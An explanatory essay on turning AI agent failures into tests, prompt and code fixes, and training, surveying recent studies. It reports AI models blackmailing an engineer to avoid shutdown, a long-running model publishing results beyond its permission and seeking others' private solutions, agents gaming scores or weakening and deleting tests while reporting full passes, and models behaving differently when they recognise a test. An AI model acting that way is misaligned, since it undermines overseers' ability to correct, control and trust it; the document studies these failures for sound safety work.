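There is little direct evidence on how often hand-written patches conflict, but Agrawal and colleagues showed how badly harmless-looking text can interact with a rule. They reversed GEPA's goal so that it searched for additions that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics. The resulting prompt contained trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins, along with the original instruction on how to format the answer. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder from the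 formatting instruction instead of filling in its answer. A developer reading that prompt would probably not have predicted the result, although an ordinary patch should do much less harm because the search was designed to find the worst additions it could.

Length alone seems to be a smaller problem. ACE's long lists beat GEPA's shorter prompts on AppWorld, and in a test with GPT-5.1, reusing stored input cut the bill for ACE's input by 83%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that brief instructions often work better for some tasks, including HotpotQA. The method in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) varied the length from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task.

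Asking a model to tidy up the whole prompt is risky. In one AppWorld experiment with a method called Dynamic Cheatsheet, a model rewrote its accumulated notes after each task. At step 60, the notes had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes. Developers should instead store each patch as a separate item, along with the incident and test that led to it, so they can remove it without changing the others and run the related tests.

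A good time to do this is when switching to a new model, since some patches will no longer help. Agrawal and colleagues tested prompts tuned for Qwen3 8B on GPT-4.1 Mini. These prompts raised the average score by 9.0 points over the original prompts, while prompts tuned for GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it by 12.2. About three quarters of the benefit carried over on average, but on the formatting benchmark the transferred prompts gained 2 points, compared with 5 for those tuned for GPT-4.1 Mini.

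Developers should replace patches with code when several of them concern the same decision and a program could make that decision exactly. Suppose the shop's prompt has acquired these rules:

- Refund the price, not the order number.
- If the customer had a discount, refund what she paid.
- If she returns one item of several, refund only that item.
- Don't refund postage unless the item was broken.

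All four sentences tell the model how to calculate an amount that the shop's records already determine. The developers can remove the amount from the refund tool's arguments and have the agent send the order, the item and the reason. The tool then calculates the refund. The agent can still choose the wrong item or misjudge the reason, so those choices need tests. The shop also needs a separate route for goodwill payments that don't follow the formula. After the change, the developers should delete the four sentences and rerun the tests for all four incidents, along with the opposite cases.

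## Using failures to train the model

Developers can also change the model's weights so that it makes the mistake less often, instead of only changing its tools, such as by renaming an argument or limiting refunds. They need either their own copy of the model or a provider that offers training as a service, so many teams can't do this. The companies that make models can, and they have failures from many products to learn from.

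Developers mainly use three training methods, which would need different data from the kettle incident:

| Method | What the shop would need | Common way to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected demonstrations | Whole runs that end with a $39 refund | The model copies bad steps along with good ones |
| Preference pairs | The complaint and order record, followed once by a refund of 39 and once by a refund of 4821 | The pair penalises a step that was fine |
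| Reinforcement learning | A test copy of the shop, a check and many varied complaints | The model learns to exploit a flaw in the check |

### Corrected demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on demonstrations, making each token the model should produce more probable given everything before it. The simplest source of demonstrations is the agent's own successful runs, such as the 14 out of 20 that gave the right refund. Training on these is called rejection sampling fine-tuning.

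According to *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026), adding failed runs to the training data makes agents worse because the model learns to imitate the errors. But in a sample of 20 runs that the researchers read by hand, at most 24% of the steps in failed runs were mistakes. Their method therefore uses a second model to mark the bad steps, so that training can leave them out and use the rest.

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) keeps the failed run and changes the request to one that the run fulfils. For example, if the agent wrongly refunds $1,450 on a $2,000 camera, the run becomes a correct demonstration for a customer who asked for a partial refund of $1,450. Extra checks, including a second judge, reduced the share of wrong labels from 5.9% to 2.9%, and relabelling 3,000 runs cost $2.98. Training on the relabelled camera run would teach the shop's agent to make partial refunds, but not to avoid the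 original mistake.

Rejection sampling produces no training data for tasks the agent fails every time. In *FailForge*, Lv, E and colleagues (2026) tried to recover such tasks. They had a large model, Kimi-K2.6, attempt 2,401 programming tasks five times each, and it failed all five attempts on 832 of them. An agent then read those failed runs along with the correct solutions and wrote general advice, such as how to trace a change through a large program. GPT-5.4 rejected any advice that gave away the solution. Kimi-K2.6 then tried each task again with the advice. The researchers deleted the advice from the successful runs and used those runs to train a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B.

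| Extra attempts at the 832 failed tasks | Tasks recovered | SWE-bench Verified score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.6% |
| Five without help | 119 | 63.0% |
| Five with a hint about the particular bug | 352 | 63.8% |
| Five with general advice | 218 | 66.2% |

The hints recovered the most tasks but produced a weaker model than the advice did, so the number of recovered failures is a poor measure of the training data's quality. About half of the 6.6-point gain came from having more solutions to hard tasks, since five unaided attempts per task gave a gain of 3.4 points. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the advice beat unaided attempts by only 0.8 points. The failures also came from the large model, not the small one that learned from them.

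### Preference pairs

A preference pair contains one situation and two continuations, a good one and a bad one. The usual training method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which compares the new model's probabilities with the old model's:

gap = log(new P(good) ÷ old P(good)) − log(new P(bad) ÷ old P(bad))

Training is meant to widen this gap, which can happen even when the good continuation becomes less likely. Suppose training cuts the probability of refunding 4821 from 30% to 1% and the probability of refunding 39 from 70% to 50%. The other 49% goes to malformed requests. The gap has grown from 0 to about 3.1, but the agent now fails half the time.

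Tang (2026) seems to have run into this problem in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*. Among 16 training configurations, those that made the good actions less likely than before caused severe forgetting of earlier skills, even though their gaps were larger. Developers should therefore monitor the probability of the good actions as well as the gap.

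If the shop pairs a whole correct run with a whole failed one, training also penalises the failed run's order lookup, even though the lookup was correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on training, recommends finding two runs that reached the same state and then took different actions, and pairing only those actions.

In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) look for such steps in failed runs. At each step, a stronger model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) suggests five alternative actions and scores them along with the original. If the original scores badly and an alternative scores well, the agent continues from the alternative on its own. The two actions go into the training data as a pair only if the agent then reaches the right answer. Training on these pairs, which covered 16% of the steps, raised an 8-billion-parameter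 agent's accuracy on 103 research questions to 49.5%, a relative gain of 37%. The test questions came from a different source than the training tasks, so what the agent learned carried over beyond the training source.

A continuation can still succeed by luck, so developers should compare it with unaided restarts from the same step. The method also needs a stronger model that can produce the right action, and such a model may not exist for the hardest failures.

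Tang made his own pairs without a stronger model by taking both continuations from the same agent's runs. He used 161 pairs from runs on τ²-bench to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. A new scaffold had already raised the average reward over 375 tasks from 0.304 to 0.338, and training raised it to 0.355. Among the airline and retail tasks, 40 improved and 25 got worse. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence that training helped, especially since he tried 16 configurations. The pairs came from the same benchmark tasks as the test, so the result doesn't show whether the agent improved on new tasks.

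### Reinforcement learning around a failure

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a check scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Developers don't have to write the correct answer, but they need a check they trust and an environment that can run thousands of attempts.

The attempts must also get different scores for the model to learn from them. If the shop runs each complaint eight times, all eight attempts succeed for only 6% of complaints when the agent fails 30% of the time, but for 92% when it fails 1% of the time. Training away rare failures therefore takes many more attempts, unless the developers can find situations that provoke them more often.

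*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generates such situations automatically. Its agent handles customer service for an online shop in τ²-bench. At regular intervals during training, a model reads failed and successful runs and lists the recurring mistakes, such as choosing the wrong version of a product. Another model writes new tasks in which those mistakes are easy to make, for example by giving the customer several similar orders. Each task is based on a sequence of tool calls that has already worked in the environment, so it has a known solution.

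The agent, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, succeeded in 66.4% of runs before training. Reinforcement learning on general tasks written in advance raised this to 69.0%, while training on tasks built around its failures raised it to 74.9%. The difference was larger for a model that had already learned from demonstrations. General tasks lowered its starting score of 74.3% to 68.1%, while the targeted ones raised it to 78.1%. The customers and orders in the test were new, but the tools and policies were the same as in training. The retail part of the benchmark has only 114 tasks, and the study did not test whether the agent had become worse at anything else.

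A flawed check does more damage in training than in a regression test, because training rewards whatever passes the check. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two such flaws. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor started counting invalid calls as failures and changed how it scored edits.

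The shop could make the same mistakes. If it scored a wrong refund as −1, a correct one as +1 and asking another question as 0, an agent unsure of the amount might learn to keep asking customers for photographs. The training tasks, like the tests, should therefore include cases in which the agent should pay promptly.

### Forgetting other skills

Changing a model's weights can affect anything it does. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers trained dozens of versions with different settings, because gentler settings reduce both forgetting and learning. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the new model's output probabilities differed from the original's.

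*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found the same advantage and traced it mainly to the training data. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, whose wording and steps are already likely for it, so its weights change less than they would with demonstrations by a person or another model. Generating new examples from the model at the start of each pass through the data may give much of the same protection against forgetting more efficiently. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that, on science questions, models learned the new task faster with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning but forgot more.

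For the refund failure, this suggests training on the agent's own 14 correct runs rather than on demonstrations written by a support manager. However, these studies used small models, and the shop would still have to run its full set of tests after training.

### Whether the lesson carries over

A model may also learn habits that only work in the scaffold it was trained on. Lv and colleagues found that models trained only on runs from the OpenHands scaffold called OpenHands tools when they worked in Claude Code, where those tools don't exist. Adding 100 Claude Code runs to the training data fixed this. With those runs added, the model trained on recovered failures solved 62.6% of SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, compared with 59.6% for the model trained without those failures. On a benchmark that covers several programming languages, they solved 50.3% and 41.0% in Claude Code. In OpenHands,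 the model trained on recovered failures did no better on that benchmark at the first attempt than the one trained on extra unaided solutions.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports how Anthropic dealt with a more serious failure. In fictional test scenarios, Claude models sometimes took actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 demonstrations of good behaviour in very similar scenarios, but this lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the demonstrations also explained the reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3%.

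The team then tried training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. These look much less like the test, but 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of the similar scenarios. The resulting model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the answers mattered too. When Claude didn't do a final rewrite of each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

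Kutasov and colleagues also report that training on documents about those principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found no such benefit in more realistic chat and agent tests of an OpenAI model. The two studies used different models, documents and tests, so neither result refutes the other, but developers shouldn't assume that what a model learns from one format will carry over to another.

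The comparison suggests that the shop's demonstrations should include the reason for the amount and cover a variety of settings. Examples involving hotel deposits and delivery fees could teach the model the difference between an identifier and a price better than a thousand examples about kettles.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described how the company turned failures in internal use into tests and training. OpenAI had given some staff monitored access to a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. It paused access after the model did things that the existing tests had not revealed. In one case, the model published results outside the company although its instructions allowed only an internal post. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem.

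The company then built tests from the incidents. It had noticed that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to retain them better. The company says this kept the model within its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. Finally, it gave users better ways to inspect long sessions.

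Before restoring access, OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than had been caught before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

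OpenAI says that doing better on the tests built from incidents led to safer behaviour in use. This is the most important claim for anyone who builds such tests, and few companies have the data to check it. But OpenAI gives no figures, and it changed the training, the monitoring and the users' controls at about the same time, so any of these could account for the safer behaviour.

The replays are better evidence about the monitor than about the training. OpenAI notes that a replayed run might not repeat the misconduct, so a few clean replays wouldn't show that the training had worked. To separate the effects of the training and the monitor, OpenAI would need to run the old and new models many times in the same environments, with and without the monitor.

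### Anthropic's automated repairs

Training experiments take a lot of researchers' time, and some of that work can be automated. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce safety failures such as political bias. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study for Anthropic, attempts this on a larger scale. Anthropic's blog gives the study a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

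It covers ten failures:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief
- jailbreaks, or complying with a disguised harmful request
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in data
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

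For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and results, proposed a training method, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents could not see the benchmark questions, use benchmark data, or copy answers from a stronger model. The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

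share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. That mean is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero.

Most of the proposals were versions of published methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals involved training the model on its own answers from cases where it had not given in to the user. For power seeking, 95% used preference pairs. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

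The improvements carried over to other tests. On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced nearly all the failures in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark instead of several, the gains did not carry over, so a company should train against several tests of each failure.

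The check for side effects was fairly lenient. It covered general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, and rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the original model's. On a test of 500 questions, a method that lowered the score from 80% to 73% would pass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may have harmed abilities they didn't measure. They also didn't test whether the repairs last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

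A monitor found 39 cases of cheating among the 1,601 methods the agents proposed. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and one lucky rerun reached the top three for the failure it targeted. The researchers excluded all 39 cases.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

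This result is weak evidence about whether people or agents have better ideas, because the agents could see their scores and try again, while the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure, compared with about four human ideas, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Chen and colleagues agree that it isn't a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

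Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the graphics chips, while one idea from a researcher could cost $1,200.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, reached 72%. This result is weaker evidence than the tests on unseen benchmarks because Petri was both the target and the measure.

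All of this depends on already having good tests of the failure. Chen and colleagues suggest that future work should automatically turn a few transcripts of a new failure into a realistic test, since an agent has no test to improve against until somebody writes one.

### Training compared with a prompt or code change

The shop can edit its prompt in minutes and spend a few dollars on test runs. Training takes longer to set up and costs more, though the amounts vary enormously:

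| | Prompt or code change | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes or hours, plus test runs | About 30 minutes for one attempt on a small model in Chen and colleagues' study; about five hours for each new version of Composer, with all the systems in place |
| Cost | Mostly the test runs | 64 graphics chips in Wang and colleagues' experiments; about 14 billion tokens for Lv and colleagues' recovery of 218 tasks |
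| Undoing it | Delete the sentence or restore the code | Return to the old weights, which also removes everything else the model learned in that training |
| Replacing the model | Test the change again | Usually train again |

Developers can easily undo the training if they kept the old weights. Removing one lesson while keeping the rest is much harder, because the weights don't store each lesson separately. Tang trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can store separately and remove, but it still mixes the lessons from all its training pairs.

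Training does have an advantage over a growing prompt, since it doesn't add text to every call. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) offer another way to avoid that extra text. They found that lessons about failures can mislead an agent if they stay in its context when those failures aren't happening, so their program shows the agent a lesson only when it detects a matching failure. It stores a new lesson only after checking that the agent recovered. The lessons also helped on new tasks, and developers can delete any of them without changing the model.

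Training is most useful when the same mistake appears across many tools and no change of wording prevents it. In the shop's case, the new argument name and the hard limit should deal with the failure and take very little work. The shop would have a better reason to train if the agent kept confusing order numbers with prices in refunds, invoices and courier bookings. It should then keep some of those cases out of the training data, because testing the model on cases it has trained on doesn't show how it handles new requests. It should also keep the hard limit, because training makes a wrong refund less likely but not impossible.

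## When fixes fit only the failures already seen

Suppose a developer at the shop fixes the kettle refund by adding a sentence to the prompt: "Refunds for broken kettles are $39." The agent now passes the refund test in every run. But when the next customer asks for a refund on a broken toaster, the agent uses her order number as the refund amount.

A suite of tests built from incidents can mislead developers in four ways, which need different remedies:

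| Problem | How it might look in the shop | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The fix fits one incident | The agent handles kettles correctly, but not toasters | New variants of the same failure |
| The choice of fixes fits the suite | After 50 rounds of edits, the prompt suits the 200 tests better than it suits customers | Tests that developers seldom consult |
| The suite represents the past | Customers now ask about subscriptions, which no test covers | Recent ordinary requests |
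| The model recognises the test | The agent takes more care with an obviously invented customer | Realistic tests and checks on live use |

### Patches that pass the tests and leave the bug

Researchers who build repair tools for ordinary programs call a patch "overfitting" if it passes the given tests but is still wrong. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) credits the term to *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). In that paper, Smith, Barr and colleagues tried two repair tools on 778 faulty versions of six short programs by students. Each program had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers generated most of the other automatically from a correct solution.

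The tools could see only the instructor's tests, and they deleted and copied pieces of code until a program passed all of them. The median patched program passed only 75% of the other set of tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools tended to break more than they fixed. That should worry the shop, because its agent already handles most requests well and a crude repair could do more harm than good.

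The tools produced better patches when they had more of the instructor's tests. Students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and the tools did about as well as the students, so the problem isn't unique to automatic repair.

Language models understand code far better than those tools, but their patches can also overfit. Yu, Cao and colleagues (*SWE-ABS*, 2026) collected 11,041 patches by leading coding agents that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. They used models to write stricter tests, partly by generating plausible but incorrect patches and adding tests to catch them. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches (19.8%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

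In one task, agents had to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. The new method accepts only text, so the code has to convert a password stored as a number. The original test used only a text password, and 25 patches passed without the conversion. Yu and colleagues' summary of the bug report doesn't mention numeric passwords, so some people would call these patches incomplete rather than wrong. The size of the problem therefore depends on how demanding the extra tests are. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points in this study, while *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* cites an earlier estimate of 6.2.

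*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) classifies the mistakes in models' repairs and finds that 16.4% are overfitting patches, which pass the developers' tests but are still wrong. These patches matter disproportionately because the tests catch many of the other mistakes.

A prompt can overfit similarly if developers paste past failures into it as examples. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) tested this on a task with made-up labels, using prompts that contained 0, 2, 4 or 8 of the validation examples. Prompts that reused more of those examples had inflated validation scores and did poorly on held-out examples.

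Automatic changes to a scaffold may not carry over either. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) criticises earlier work for improving scaffolds on the same benchmark used to report final scores. In its experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gains carried over only weakly to held-out tasks, and searching for better scaffolds did no better than simple ways of using more computation on each task.

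### Agents that weaken the tests

An agent that has to make a test pass can also do it by changing the test. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, Lee (2026) examined 300 reports from a system of agents that wrote and repaired tests for a large business website. One test required a value to equal 5. On its fourth repair attempt, the agent rewrote the test to accept almost any value other than zero or nothing. In another case, it deleted a test that it couldn't repair, and the final report showed a 100% pass rate for the tests that remained.

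The shop's equivalent would be to replace "exactly one new refund, for $39.00" with "a new refund", which a payment of $4,821 would satisfy.

Lee's evidence comes from one prototype, and he doesn't say how often the agents did this. Those agents had permission to edit tests because repairing tests was their job. An agent that repairs the shop's prompt doesn't need that permission, so the developers can let it read the seen tests but not change them. Lee recommends that a person approve any change to what a test requires or to which tests run. Each release report should also state the number of tests, so a missing one is easy to notice.

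### Consulting the same tests too often

Developers can overfit to a test suite without changing the tests or copying anything from them. Suppose the shop tries ten edits to the prompt. Each edit fixes the agent's handling of 4% of all requests and breaks it for another 4%, so none of them improves the agent overall. On a suite of 100 tests, though, an edit will usually fix slightly more tests than it breaks, or slightly fewer, by chance. If the developers keep every edit that raises the score, and the effects add up, the score will rise by about 11 points while customers are no better off.

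Running each test more often doesn't prevent this, because the luck lies in which requests became tests.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why the usual confidence interval for a test score is no longer valid once developers base edits on earlier scores. The interval assumes that nobody used the tests to choose the version being scored, but an edit based on earlier scores makes the new version depend on those tests.

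One recommended method, Thresholdout, limits what developers learn each time they consult the held-out tests. It compares a version's score on the working tests with its score on the held-out ones. If the two scores are close, the developers learn only that. Otherwise they receive the held-out score with random noise added. Developers can then consult the held-out tests a very large number of times and still get reliable results, as long as their versions don't overfit the working tests too often.

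Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler argument that counts the possible answers. If the held-out tests return only "accept" or "reject", ten decisions can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different histories, which lead to at most 1,024 different next versions. Let β be the largest chance that the held-out tests give a misleading score for any one of these, if it had been chosen without looking. The chance that they mislead for the version the developers actually reach is then at most

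1,024 × β

To keep this below 5%, β has to be below about 0.005%. If the tests return a whole-number score from 0 to 100, there are about 10²⁰ histories, and β has to be far smaller. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 500 tests are enough to ensure that the next score is no more than ten points too high after ten accept-or-reject answers, compared with about 2,500 after ten whole-number scores.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply this idea to agents that improve themselves. Their method, REUSE, tells the program that proposes changes only whether it accepted one. It compares the old and new versions by their flips, as McNemar's exact test does, and requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. With one proposed change per round and a 5% limit on the chance of ever accepting a false improvement, the p-value in round t, after p earlier acceptances,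 must be no higher than

0.05 ÷ [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p)]

C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways the p acceptances could have fallen among the earlier rounds. In round 1 the limit is 0.0125, which a change meets if it gains seven tests and loses none. In round 10, after three acceptances, the limit is about 0.00000027, and it takes 22 gains without a loss. (REUSE makes the limits slightly stricter, because it also reserves part of the 5% for estimating the size of each improvement.)

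Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on programs that classify forest types. Under the other methods, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements, compared with none under REUSE. But the best of those methods still produced programs that performed within 0.04 percentage points of REUSE's, so accepting some useless changes did little harm there. It may do more harm to an agent, because each useless sentence in the prompt can interact with later ones.

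The experiment also based its decisions on 2,000 or 10,000 examples, while the shop has 200 tests. The guarantee requires a random sample of the tasks the system will face, and a collection of past incidents is not a random sample. The shop should use the seen tests for everyday edits and check the held-out ones only before a release.

### How well past failures predict new ones

A new model may fail on requests that earlier models handled without trouble, and tests built from old failures can miss this even if nobody has overfitted to them. The forecasting experiment by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI gives some evidence of how much these tests miss. The team tried to predict whether each of nine kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or extremism, would become more or less common after each of three model releases. They had each new model continue ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and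 they also looked at its results on "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave.

The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Tests on ordinary conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these, and tests on prompts that had caused trouble before did so in 7. For example, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, but the failure rate on the prompts that had caused trouble before had risen from 1.8% to 4.1%.

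Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so they couldn't show a change in either direction, even though the real rate changed by a factor of 2.5 to 18. A regression suite that every version passes can't show such changes either. Without those three cases, the ordinary conversations were right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10, a much smaller difference than with them included.

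The comparison covers only disallowed content in chat, because OpenAI had no challenging prompts for the other kinds of misbehaviour, so it is not direct evidence about agents that pay refunds or edit files. The researchers also finalized the predictions used here after all three releases, although they had not yet looked at the real rates for GPT-5.4.

The method also did not beat a very simple forecast overall. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared their predictions with the assumption that each rate would stay as it was under GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer for 8. Ordinary traffic therefore seems most useful for noticing large changes before a release.

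Traffic also goes out of date. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had recent OpenAI models continue about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were wrong by a factor of roughly 3 on average, which is surprisingly good for such old conversations. But for the six kinds most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. They also report an average error of 3.6 for a group of eight kinds that includes all six. The two figures are hard to reconcile, though a few extreme cases or a different way of averaging might explain the difference. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, so it makes sense that they predict agents' behaviour poorly.

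The shop's developers should still use old incidents to check whether old failures have returned. They also need to test the agent on last month's requests, including those that went well, to find out how it will treat next month's customers.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify runs and found that models can easily tell most tests from real use. GPT-5.2's reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

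A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that knowledge, so the researchers also searched the model's reasoning for what they call metagaming, or thinking about how somebody will oversee or score the work. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations, 29% of runs on SWE-bench, and 62% of runs in tests for scheming. A separate score for how much this thinking affected the model's decisions was also far higher in the scheming tests than in real use. Both measures depend on another model's reading of the reasoning, and the reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced the answer.

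If an agent behaves more carefully in tests, a repair can seem to work when the only change is that the agent is being tested. The shop's developers should look for details that reveal the refund request is a test, such as a customer called "Test User" with a single order, and replace them with details like those in live accounts. They can also compare the failure rate in tests with the rate in similar live requests. If the agent never overpays in tests but still overpays real customers, the tests differ from real use in some way. The difference may be in the data or the tools, rather than the model recognizing the test.

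### Keeping some variants back

The shop can guard against most of these problems with the following procedure:

1. Write variants of each failure before anybody works on the fix. Change the product, the customer's wording, the order number and the number of items, and include opposite cases in which a large refund is correct.
2. Choose some variants at random to hold out. Keep near-copies together, because a held-out request that differs from a seen one by a single word is hardly new.
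3. Hide the held-out variants and their traces from everyone who makes fixes, including coding agents and programs that rewrite prompts. Someone else should run them, report only whether the version is acceptable, and record every use.
4. Never train on them or copy them into prompts, lists of lessons or the agent's memory.
5. Run the old and new versions on both the seen and the held-out cases, and compare the improvements.
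6. Draw a fresh random sample of recent requests before each release, remove personal data, and run both versions on those too.

The record of uses matters because people may forget or leave out earlier attempts. *The Price of Choosing Examples* describes a possible misuse in which someone reports a small search but omits unlogged rounds of prompt editing.

Suppose the shop has 100 seen requests and 100 held-out variants, and runs each once. The new version passes 98 of the seen requests and 80 of the variants. The gap is 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 27, so it is unlikely to be luck. There are still two explanations for it, which the developers can separate by running the old version again on both sets:

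| Passes out of 100 | Seen requests | Held-out variants |
|---|---|---|
| New version | 98 | 80 |
| Old version, if the fix is too narrow | 70 | 70 |
| Old version, if the variants are harder | 70 | 52 |

If the old version passes 70% of both sets, the fix gained 28 points on the seen requests and only 10 on the variants, so about a third of the improvement carried over. If it passes 70% of the seen requests and 52% of the variants, the fix gained 28 points on each, and the variants are harder. In both cases, the new version still fails 20% of the variants, so it needs more work. With 200 complaints a year, a 2% failure rate would mean 4 failures and a 20% rate would mean 40. Forty is the better forecast if the variants resemble what new customers write.

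The developers will want to read the 20 failed variants, but each variant they read becomes a seen case that the shop has to replace. A reasonable compromise is to release five of the 20, write five replacements, and keep the other 15 hidden.

A small held-out set gives little evidence of whether fixes work beyond the failures already seen. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system in which agents improve other agents while seeing only the training part of a fixed set of tests. On its largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The paper argues that such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence, but the held-out gain amounts to only two cases. If each case ran once per version and had an 80% chance of passing, an unchanged agent would gain two or more cases by chance over a quarter of the time. The paper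 is more cautious about its other suites, which had four to eight held-out cases, and it doesn't hold any out when a suite has fewer than 20 cases.

A random sample of traffic has a similar limit. If the agent fails 2% of requests, a random sample of 100 recent requests has an 87% chance of including at least one failure. If it fails one request in 1,000, the chance is about 10%. Random samples are therefore good for finding common new failures, while variants of known incidents are better for rare ones.

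### Whether fixing incidents leaves the cause in place

Held-out refund requests can show that a fix works for toasters as well as kettles, but not whether the mistake is part of a wider problem that will appear somewhere else. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes this objection to OpenAI's handling of the long-running model that got round its restrictions. He praises the company for pausing the model and publishing what happened, but he thinks the incidents all happened because the model puts finishing its task above its instructions and its user's obvious wishes. In his view, a company that keeps patching individual problems without removing that cause is "sitting on a time bomb".

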